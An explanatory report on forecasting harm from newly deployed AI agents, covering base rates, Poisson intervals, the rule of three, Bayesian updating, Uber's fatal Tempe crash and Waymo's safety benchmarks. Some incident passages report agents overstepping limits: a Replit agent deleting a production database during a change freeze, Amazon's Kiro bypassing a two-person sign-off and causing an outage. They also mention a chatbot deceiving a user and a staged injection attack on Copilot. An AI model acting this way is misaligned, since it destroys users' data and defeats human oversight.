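# Forecasting Harm from Newly Deployed AI Agents Using Past Accident Records

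## What the forecast is about: agents, deaths and other harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools or machinery towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. A program that finds a flight, picks a seat and pays with its user's card is an agent, unlike one that only recommends the flight. Companies release agents to thousands or millions of people at once, and an organisation about to do so needs to know how much harm to expect in the first year. Because a new agent has no record apart from tests, a forecaster may base a starting estimate on the early accidents of older machines, such as self-driving cars, surgical devices and industrial robots.

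*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, on a "standoff" between hospitals and AI companies over who will control medical agents and take responsibility for them. Anderson said that in most US states, the hospital or doctor is liable when an AI tool harms a patient. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance. To price such a policy, an insurer has to estimate harm that has mostly not happened yet.

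### Terms

The forecast uses five more terms, illustrated here with invented numbers. A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable past cases. If 4 of 200 earlier hospital scheduling systems contributed to a patient's death in their first year, the base rate is 2 per cent. The *reference class* is that group, here the 200 scheduling systems. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the 50 million tasks that users give an agent in a year. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, so five wrongly cancelled operations in 50 million tasks give a rate of one per 10 million. *Early deployment* lasts from a system's first real-world use until it has enough exposure to give a useful estimate of its own harm rate. An agent whose most feared error occurs once in 10 million tasks is still in early deployment after its first million.

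Under this definition, early deployment has no fixed length. If an agent handles a million tasks a day, an error that occurs once in a thousand tasks will appear within hours, but one that occurs once in a billion may take years. The same product can therefore be well past early deployment for a common harm, such as lost files, but have barely begun it for a rare one, such as deaths.

Exposure is harder to pin down for software than for cars. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counted tool calls, meaning single actions such as running a piece of code or sending a message, and drew a sample of 998,481 from customers' use of its Claude models. But a coding agent may make two hundred tool calls in one task, and its harm rate per call would then look two hundred times lower than its rate per task. Nor is every call much of an opportunity for harm. By Claude's own classification,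 only 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, which is about 8,000 of them. A forecaster worried about permanent damage could reasonably divide by those 8,000 and get a rate 125 times higher from the same events. (Reversible actions can do harm too, if nobody reverses them in time.)

Sources also differ on what they call an agent, so a borrowed count may cover the wrong systems. Anthropic's definition includes any system with tools that let it act, and 73 per cent of the sampled calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on US negligence law, uses a much narrower definition, which covers systems that decide for themselves how and when to carry out a multi-step task, and systems that can also write and run their own code without prompting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our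 Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public repositories and deliberately included ordinary chatbots for comparison. In 453 of the incidents, the user took part in every step.

### Why older technologies count deaths, and why agents fit badly

Safety records for cars, medical devices and factory machinery rely heavily on deaths, partly because deaths are hard to hide. Families ask questions, and in most countries an official has to record a cause. Death also has the same meaning everywhere, whereas employers may disagree about what counts as a minor injury, and it is the outcome people most want to prevent. But deaths are rare, so a dangerous new system can run for a long time without causing one.

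For software agents the drawback is much worse, because so little of the harm on record is physical. Wang and colleagues illustrate each of their twelve types of failure with one high-autonomy incident, and eleven of these incidents involve software acting on data, money, accounts or other people's work. A coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Another agent, asked to tidy a desktop, removed a folder holding about fifteen years of family photographs. The only death among the twelve incidents was of a Tesla driver using the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system.

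Even these events need sorting before anyone counts them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realized harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from failures that someone has only demonstrated. The Replit deletion is realized harm. An emailed attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data is a demonstration, because researchers staged it and no source documented harm to a customer.

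A forecast that covers only deaths would therefore leave out most of what a software agent is likely to do wrong. A useful forecast also needs separate estimates for lost data, lost money, breaches of privacy and interrupted service. Deaths still belong in it, partly because courts have long given bodily injury more weight than economic loss, as Abungu notes in explaining the article's focus on personal injury. Deaths are also the harm counted best and longest in the records of older machines. But they are the harm agents have so far caused least, and cars and factory robots offer hardly any parallel for the harm agents cause most often.

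### Four routes from an agent's act to a death

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the injury the "chain of harm", and requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. This requirement separates involvement from causation, which accident records often don't distinguish. A system is *involved* in a death if it was part of the event, but it *caused* the death only if its behaviour contributed to it. How hard it is to tell the two apart depends on the route to harm.

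Agents can cause deaths most directly through **control of machinery**. Abungu imagines an agent that manages household devices and turns on an electric stove while the resident sleeps, setting fire to something nearby. Driver assistance systems have already been involved in deaths. In the fatal Tesla trip that Wang and colleagues cite, the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes. Hoffmann reports that US road-safety investigators found many crashes in which the automated system handed control back less than one second before impact. A record that lists only who was driving at impact would miss the system's part in such a crash, because the human was formally in charge by then. Apart from that gap, older accident records should help most with forecasting this kind of harm, since the physical events are similar.

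**Decisions about a person's care or benefits** can cause deaths that are harder to recognize. In Abungu's opening scenario, a hospital relies on an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. The death wouldn't look like an accident, because the patient was already gravely ill and the death certificate would presumably name the heart disease. To attribute the death to the agent, someone would have to work out the correct order of the list and show that earlier surgery would have saved the patient.

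Brazil has a similar dispute. In May 2026 the state of Minas Gerais introduced Core-MG, a system that ranks patients waiting for public hospital care by severity. The state government had already announced, in Agência Minas' *Saúde de Minas aposta em inteligência artificial para acelerar decisões*, that AI would help staff to triage cases and direct transfers between hospitals. Gizmodo's *Family Blames AI Hospital System After Woman Dies Waiting for ICU Bed* reports that a 32-year-old woman died a few hours after she reached intensive care. According to IBTimes UK, her relatives blame a five-day wait and an automated score that they say understated how ill she was. Neither has been shown to have caused her death. It is also unclear how much the system does without a doctor's approval, so it may not be an agent in the strict sense.

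The government's figures favour the system. Agência Minas reported that it handled more than 120,000 admissions in its first month, and that deaths were 36 per cent lower than in the same period a year earlier. Daily requests rose from about 2,500 to about 4,500. If the earlier average also held a year before, and both systems counted the same way, deaths per request fell by nearly two thirds. But the extra requests may have been for milder cases, which would lower the rate without saving anyone. *Novo sistema de regulação da saúde em Minas é alvo de críticas* (Acessa.com, 2026) reports that prosecutors told a legislative hearing they could not see how many patients had died while waiting for a bed, which is the central number in the dispute. The state health council said it had asked for a gradual rollout, starting in regions with lower demand, which would have allowed a fair comparison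 with regions still on the old system in the same month. Neither the one death nor the monthly total is enough to establish whether the system is safe.

Errors on this route can also persist. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set home care hours for people with disabilities and miscalculated them for more than 19 per cent of recipients. Recipients complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

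**Influence on a user** is a route to harm in which a person takes the final action. Wang and colleagues include a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment who died while travelling to meet a chatbot persona that had told him it was real and given him an address. They also include a 14-year-old who died by suicide after a relationship with a companion chatbot. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a woman who had been taking epilepsy medication. All three cases concern conversation, so a strict definition of an agent would exclude them. A forecaster should still include this route, because an agent that manages someone's appointments or prescriptions will usually talk to that person as well.

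**Disruption of a service people depend on** can affect people who have never heard of the agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which lists disruption of critical infrastructure alongside injury. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took one of the company's cloud services offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. Wang and colleagues report no deaths from it, but the same outage in a system that dispatches ambulances could kill people. Those deaths might appear only as a slightly higher death toll across a city that day, with no identifiable victims, so a database built from individual incidents would probably record the outage and miss the deaths.

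### Three claims that a forecast from older machines relies on

People who cite the early history of cars or robots as a guide to AI agents usually have three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that new technologies kill more people per use at first. This rate can fall even as total deaths rise. If 1,000 robots are involved in one death a year and, a decade later, 100,000 robots are involved in twenty, deaths have risen twentyfold while the rate has fallen by four fifths. The rate might start high because operators are inexperienced and designers have not yet learned from failures. It might also start low, if the first users are careful and relax later. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, give some support to this second possibility. New users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750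 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching.

A stronger claim is that the early harm rate of one technology predicts the early harm rate of another. This could be false even if every technology had started out dangerous and improved. Suppose each one's rate halved over its first five years, but the starting rates differed a thousandfold. A forecaster would then know roughly how an agent's harm rate should change but have almost no idea where it starts. Nobody has a way to convert miles driven into tasks completed, either. Forecasters would also have to decide which older technology, if any, is the right comparison.

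The remaining claim is that incident records are good enough to support the claims about early danger and about prediction. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database, which depends on journalism, over-represents events that grab attention. Because novelty grabs attention, the database could show an early peak in harm that never occurred. If a machine harms ten people every year at constant exposure, and the press covers nine cases in the first year and three in the fifth, the machine will appear to have become three times safer. Records also often lack exposure data. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry of 487 records has no count of the agents in use, so it cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They point out that NASA's voluntary aviation reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen either. Where the records are this weak, they can neither confirm nor refute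 the two claims.

The forecast itself proceeds in this order:

1. State what the agent can do, who will use it, which kinds of harm to forecast and which routes to a death are open.
2. Choose a unit of exposure and estimate how much of it the first year will bring.
3. Choose one or more reference classes and calculate their harm rates, with the uncertainty that small counts leave.
4. Adjust those rates for unreported events and for cases where the machine was involved but not a cause.
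5. Compare the result with the harm that agents have already done, and decide how much weight each source deserves.
6. Multiply rate by exposure to get a range for each kind of harm, or conclude that the evidence supports no number.
7. Revise the forecast as the agent builds up its own record.

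## Calculating a harm rate when deaths are few or absent

Suppose an agent has handled 20 million tasks and contributed to two deaths. Dividing deaths by tasks gives a harm rate of one death per 10 million tasks. But the count depends partly on chance, which can easily double the apparent rate or reduce it to zero when deaths are this few. A forecaster therefore needs to know the range of rates compatible with the count.

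### The Poisson model

Statisticians usually describe rare events with the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. The expected number of events, written μ, is the rate multiplied by the exposure. The probability of seeing exactly k events is then

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). If the agent's true rate is one death per 10 million tasks, μ is 2 over 20 million tasks. The probability of no deaths is 14 per cent, of one death 27 per cent, of two 27 per cent, of three 18 per cent and of four or more 14 per cent. If seven companies each ran an equally dangerous agent for 20 million tasks, on average one of them would have a clean record and another would have at least four deaths.

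Forecasters usually estimate the death rate from the count by calculating a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. After a single death, the lower limit for μ, the expected number of deaths, is the value at which the chance of one or more deaths is 2.5 per cent. Solving 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 0.0253. The upper limit is the value at which the chance of one death or none is 2.5 per cent, and solving e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025 gives μ = 5.57. If the death occurred in 20 million tasks, the interval for the rate runs from one death per 790 million tasks to one per 3.6 million.

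*Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, a McMaster University teaching page, lists the limits for other small counts. Dividing a limit by the exposure gives the corresponding limit on the rate.

| Deaths observed | Lower limit (expected deaths) | Upper limit (expected deaths) | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 | – |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 | 30 |
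| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 | 14 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 13.06 | 6 |

For any other count k, a spreadsheet can calculate the limits from the chi-square distribution. The lower limit is half the 2.5th percentile with 2k degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5th percentile with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom. Even these wide ranges are too narrow if deaths come in clusters, as when one faulty update harms several patients. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion.

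### What a clean record can rule out

If nobody has died, the simple division gives a rate of zero, which is no use for a forecast. The record can still rule out high rates. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out the calculation for small medical trials, and it works the same way for tasks. If each of n independent tasks has a probability p of causing a death, the chance of no deaths at all is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the p that makes a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

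(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 20 million tasks without a death, the forecaster can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one death per 6.7 million tasks.

For zero deaths, the table gives an upper limit of 3.69, while the rule of three gives 3. The table uses an ordinary 95 per cent interval, which allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end. When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and can't be too high, so the interval gives 97.5 per cent confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. The rule of three puts the whole 5 per cent at the upper end.

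In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality in their keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of death is no higher than 3 per cent.

An upper limit is a poor best estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old one caused a serious reaction in 0.15 per cent of patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old risk, but only because 167 patients are too few to give a lower limit. A hospital that treated 1.8 per cent as the expected risk would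 reject the new contrast agent because its record was short.

Using the limit as a cautious estimate can even hide a danger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, which implied a 1.8 per cent chance that she had the disorder. The paper's best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, and it raised her chance of having the disorder to 5.3 per cent.

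*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding several upper limits together makes the total too pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster lists three ways an agent could kill someone, none of which has happened in n tasks. Adding the three separate limits of 3/n gives 9/n, but the limit for all three together is still 3/n, because none of them caused a death in those n tasks.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

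The same arithmetic lies behind a well-known result about self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the distance is

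n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C at 0.95 and R at 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million miles. The rule of three gives the same figure, because 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The formula's only inputs are the benchmark rate and the confidence level, so it isn't specific to cars. Better sensors can't shorten the required distance, but they make a fleet more likely to cover it without killing anyone. To show that an agent causes no more than one death per billion tasks, a company would need 3 billion tasks without a death, which takes over eight years at a million tasks a day. Testing for more frequent harms requires much less exposure. US drivers reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and showing that a fleet does no worse takes only 3.9 million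 miles without an injury.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance. Measuring a death rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, a fleet would need to record about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means driving 8.8 billion miles.

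The assumption of a hundred cars is out of date. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, accepted the figure of 8.8 billion miles but pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. The same fleet would cover 275 million miles in less than six months.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model relies on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. It also doesn't matter much for the 8.8 billion, since the approximation works well with 96 deaths. It does matter for fleets that are far safer than human drivers. For a fleet with a death rate 90 per cent lower, RAND's formula for demonstrating an improvement gives about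 70 million miles. That figure cannot be right, because even with no deaths, 70 million miles is well short of the 275 million needed to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers.

### Adding earlier knowledge

A forecaster who has records of older machines can combine them with the agent's own record. The *gamma-Poisson update* does this by starting from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which rates seem plausible before the new data arrive. The prior here is a gamma distribution with a shape a and an exposure b. Its mean is a/b, and it counts for as much as a record of a events in b units of exposure. After k events in n further units, the shape becomes a + k and the exposure becomes b + n, so the new estimate is

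(a + k) / (b + n)

The update is simple addition because the prior and the Poisson probability have the same form as functions of the rate. The prior gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), and the Poisson probability of the new record is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which adds their exponents.

Suppose a forecaster estimates from older machines that an agent will contribute to one death per 10 million tasks, and gives this estimate as much weight as an observed record of one death in 10 million tasks (a = 1, b = 10 million). If the agent then completes 20 million tasks without a death, the estimate falls to 1 in 30 million. If it contributes to one death during those tasks, the estimate is 2 in 30 million, or one in 15 million. Unlike dividing observed deaths by tasks, this method never produces a rate of zero.

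The result depends heavily on how much weight the prior gets. Priors of 0.1 deaths in 1 million tasks and ten deaths in 100 million have the same mean, but after the same clean record the first gives an estimate of one death per 210 million tasks and the second gives one per 12 million. Choosing between them sets the credibility weight of the older record, which depends on how closely the older machines resemble the agent.

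A prior can also contain assumptions that its author never intended. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues used the beta distribution, which serves the same purpose for a probability per patient. They fitted it to two sensible judgements, an expected risk of 0.15 per cent, as with the old substance, and a 95 per cent chance that the risk was below 0.75 per cent. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate fell sevenfold to 0.022 per cent. The clean record was weak evidence of a lower risk, because the old substance would have had a 78 per cent chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. Most of the drop came from the shape of the prior, which put more than half of its probability on risks below one in 100 million. A prior with the same mean and a shape parameter of 1 would have given an estimate of 0.12 per cent.

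Trying to avoid prior judgements doesn't help. When Winkler and colleagues applied several "noninformative" priors, which are meant to express no opinion, to data on the same 167 patients, the upper limits ranged from almost zero to 1.8 per cent. A forecaster should therefore work out what a prior implies at its extremes and repeat the calculation with at least one other prior.

### Missing exposure and unreported deaths

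All of these methods need a figure for exposure, which many incident records lack. Suppose a scheduling agent has contributed to four deaths in 400 million tasks, and a prescribing agent to one death in 10 million. The scheduling agent has contributed to more deaths, but its death rate per task is a tenth of the prescribing agent's. If the prescribing agent's exposure could be anything from 5 million to 50 million tasks, the range for its death rate, already 220-fold because it is based on a single death, widens to 2,200-fold.

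Drug regulators face a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. For an effect that never appeared in clinical trials, the guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the number of trial patients. This can make a rare effect look common. If the trials had 300 patients, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 per cent, even if millions of people later take the drug and only a handful report the effect.

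Databases also miss events. The *reporting share* is the fraction of harmful events that reaches the database, and dividing the count by it gives an estimate of the true total. If a database holds six deaths from 60 million tasks and the reporting share is 20 per cent, the estimated total is 30 deaths, and the rate rises from one per 10 million to one per 2 million. Kalra and Paddock make this correction for human drivers: if 25 per cent of injuries go unreported, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles become 103. (Their figure for crashes doesn't follow in the same way. With 60 per cent unreported, 190 crashes would become 475, but they give 382.)

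When no deaths are recorded, dividing the count by the reporting share still gives zero, so the forecaster has to multiply the exposure by that share instead. If 20 per cent of deaths are reported, 20 million tasks are equivalent to only 4 million fully monitored ones. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of one death per 1.3 million tasks, compared with one per 6.7 million before the correction. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who meet a claim of no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

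The share of deaths that get reported is usually a guess, so the forecast should show a range. If that share is between 10 and 50 per cent, six reported deaths could mean 12 to 60 actual deaths, before allowing for random variation.

### Rates that change as a system matures

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but engineers keep changing a new system. Suppose an agent contributes to ten deaths in its first 10 million tasks, four in the next 10 million and one in the 10 million after that. The pooled rate is 15 in 30 million, or one per 2 million, but the latest rate is one per 10 million. A forecast from the pooled record would therefore be five times too high, and one from the first period alone would be ten times too high.

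A *learning curve* describes this kind of fall, in which experience leads to fixes. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that widespread use of self-driving cars would make them safer sooner, because they would drive more miles and learn faster. Reliability engineers also use the *bathtub curve*, in which the failure rate starts high as defective units fail, levels out, and rises again as parts wear out. The early fall can occur even if nobody improves the design, because the defective units drop out. This explanation fits factory robots better than software agents, because every copy of an agent runs the same code. A new version can also bring new faults to every user at once, so the old version's clean record is only partial evidence about the new one.

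Counting each version separately avoids mixing different rates, but it leaves fewer deaths in each count. A drop from three deaths in one period to one in the next, over the same exposure, is weak evidence that the rate fell. If the rate had stayed constant, each of the four deaths would have been equally likely to occur in either period, and the later period would have had one death or none 31 per cent of the time.

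### Programmes that stop at the first death

A company may suspend a programme as soon as somebody dies, as Uber did with its self-driving tests in 2018. If the programme had reached exposure T by then, 1/T overestimates its death rate on average, because the death determined when the count ended.

If the true rate is one death per 10 million tasks, there is a 63 per cent chance that the first death comes before 10 million tasks. The estimate 1/T, where T is the number of tasks up to the first death, is then too high. Large overestimates are also much more likely than large underestimates. There is nearly a 10 per cent chance that the death comes within the first million tasks, which makes the estimate at least ten times too high. An estimate at least ten times too low would require 100 million tasks without a death, which has a chance of about 1 in 22,000. Very early deaths produce such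 large estimates that the mean of 1/T is infinite.

If a programme stops at its kth death after T tasks, and k is at least 2, the unbiased estimate of its death rate is (k − 1)/T. Unbiased means that the estimate is right on average over many such programmes. The formula leaves out the final death because the stopping rule guaranteed that the record would end with one. A programme that stops at its third death after 30 million tasks therefore has an estimated rate of 2 deaths per 30 million tasks. When k is 1, the formula gives zero, which can't be right because a death has occurred. The proof that the formula is unbiased doesn't cover this case, and no other formula based on T alone is unbiased for every possible rate.

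A forecaster can instead use 0.69/T, which is as likely to be too high as too low. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.025/T to 3.69/T. The gamma-Poisson update needs no adjustment, because one death in T tasks changes the prior in the same way whether or not the death ended the programme.

Neither method corrects for bias in which programmes the forecaster looks at. Suppose 100 companies each plan a trial of a million tasks and stop if someone dies. The true rate in every trial is one death per 10 million tasks. About ten trials will have a death, and those ten will probably get most of the press coverage. Each of them suggests a rate above one per million. All 100 trials together would have about ten deaths in 95 million tasks, which is close to the true rate, but the forecaster can only calculate this by finding the 90 or so trials in which nobody died.

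## Reading the record of autonomous vehicles

Self-driving cars have one of the most detailed early accident records of any machines that act on their own. Police attend many of the crashes, and since 2021 a federal order has required US operators to report them. Safety records differ greatly between operators. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian by the time the fleet had driven about three million miles. Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, with about three crashes that police recorded as causing serious injury or death.

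### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last seconds before the crash in detail.

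The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it relabelled her several times as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

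With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that she would be in the car's path. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to prevent needless sudden stops, and the car didn't alert the operator when the pause began. When the pause ended, the car sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

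The operator had looked up about a second earlier. While the car was moving, she had spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Volvo's emergency braking system could have compensated for her inattention, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

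The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The software was one cause among several, and with better supervision, the same software faults might not have led to a death.

Uber's earlier incidents gave little warning of the fatal crash in Tempe. In the preceding 18 months, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In the other two, the Uber car hit a bent bollard and a parked car. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Anyone forecasting from those incidents would have expected more rear-end collisions, but an engineer reviewing the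 design could have found the failure to account for jaywalkers, the one-second pause and the disabled automatic braking before anybody died.

### One death in three million miles

Uber's mileage has to be estimated from scattered announcements. Transport Topics' *Uber’s Self-Driving Fleet Logs More Than 1 Million Autonomous Miles* reported the first million about a year after the company began offering rides in Pittsburgh. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Uber’s AI Self-Driving Cars and Trucks Have Already Driven 2M+ Autonomous Miles* (2018) carried a company announcement that the total had passed two million by January 2018 and that the latest million had taken 100 days. At that pace, the cars would have reached 2.7 million by the day of the crash. Streetsblog USA's *Car Companies Failed at Regulating Themselves* (2018) put the figure at about 3 million.

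Uber's record of one death in 3 million miles is a rate of 33 per 100 million miles. This is about 29 times the human rate that Streetsblog USA gave for comparison, one death per 86 million miles, or about 1.2 per 100 million. The 95 per cent interval for Uber's rate runs from 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles. Because Uber suspended testing after the death, the interval for a programme that stops at its first death fits better, and its upper limit is 123. Both intervals include the human rate.

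The crash was still some evidence against Uber. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had only a 3.4 per cent chance of killing anyone in 3 million miles. But people examined Uber's mileage because of the death. If ten companies had each driven 3 million miles as safely as humans, there would have been a 29 per cent chance that at least one of their fleets killed someone.

Some early estimates had errors beyond those caused by the small number of deaths. Days after the crash, Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, divided the one Arizona death by the 485,000 miles that driverless cars had covered in California tests in 2017. The result was about 200 times the human rate. Smith, who worked at NASA, cautioned that a single death was too few to rely on, but using mileage from different cars in a different state was a bigger mistake.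 Uber's own mileage gives a rate about six times lower.

A clean record would have been equally weak evidence. In 2017 Government Technology reported that Missy Cummings, who ran a robotics laboratory at Duke University, was unimpressed by Uber's first million miles and pointed to RAND's figure of 275 million miles. One death at 3 million miles could not establish a rate either, but the investigation showed how such deaths happen. A person supervising a machine that rarely fails tends to stop watching, which the NTSB called automation complacency. The same problem is likely when a company relies on an employee to catch an AI agent's mistakes.

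### Waymo's serious crashes and the human benchmark

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.01 crashes per million miles that seriously injured or killed someone, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo's percentages imply about 3 such crashes over those miles, where human drivers would have had 58.

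The 95 per cent interval for three crashes is 0.62 to 8.77, or 1 to 15 per cent of 58. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the gap between 3 and 58, and the comparison depends mainly on whether 58 is correct.

To calculate the human crash rate, Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles on comparable roads, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For crashes with any injury, they also adjust for the estimated 32 per cent that are never reported to the police, which raises the human rate by 47 per cent. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent rather than 82. They make no such adjustment for serious injuries, so the figure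 of 58 may be slightly too low.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and the human drivers it compares them with. US police reports for 2022 show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

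Waymo chose its cities, so its low crash count may partly reflect easier driving conditions. Local benchmarks address part of this concern. Human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Over Waymo's total mileage, they would have had 106 serious crashes at San Francisco's rate and 27 at Phoenix's, compared with Waymo's three. But none of the five cities gets much snow, so the record offers no evidence about winter driving. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for time of day, although driving is more dangerous late at night. If the taxis work later than most drivers, the comparison is biased against Waymo.

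Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo's Atlanta results show a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver would be. Waymo replies that the comparison is meant to show the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive drunk. Comparing Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars provides a partial check. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25 million miles and found that injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent lower than for people driving recent models.

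### Which crashes count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, did its own analysis of the federal crash reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates, crashes on private land and cases in which the automation was off, which left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They then judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who left the scene.

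Only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes passed this test. Dividing all 736 by mileage and comparing the result with police records would have made the automated cars' crash rate look almost five times as high as it was. The 22 per cent included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same cities and years. The Waymo cars' rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 per cent over a longer period.

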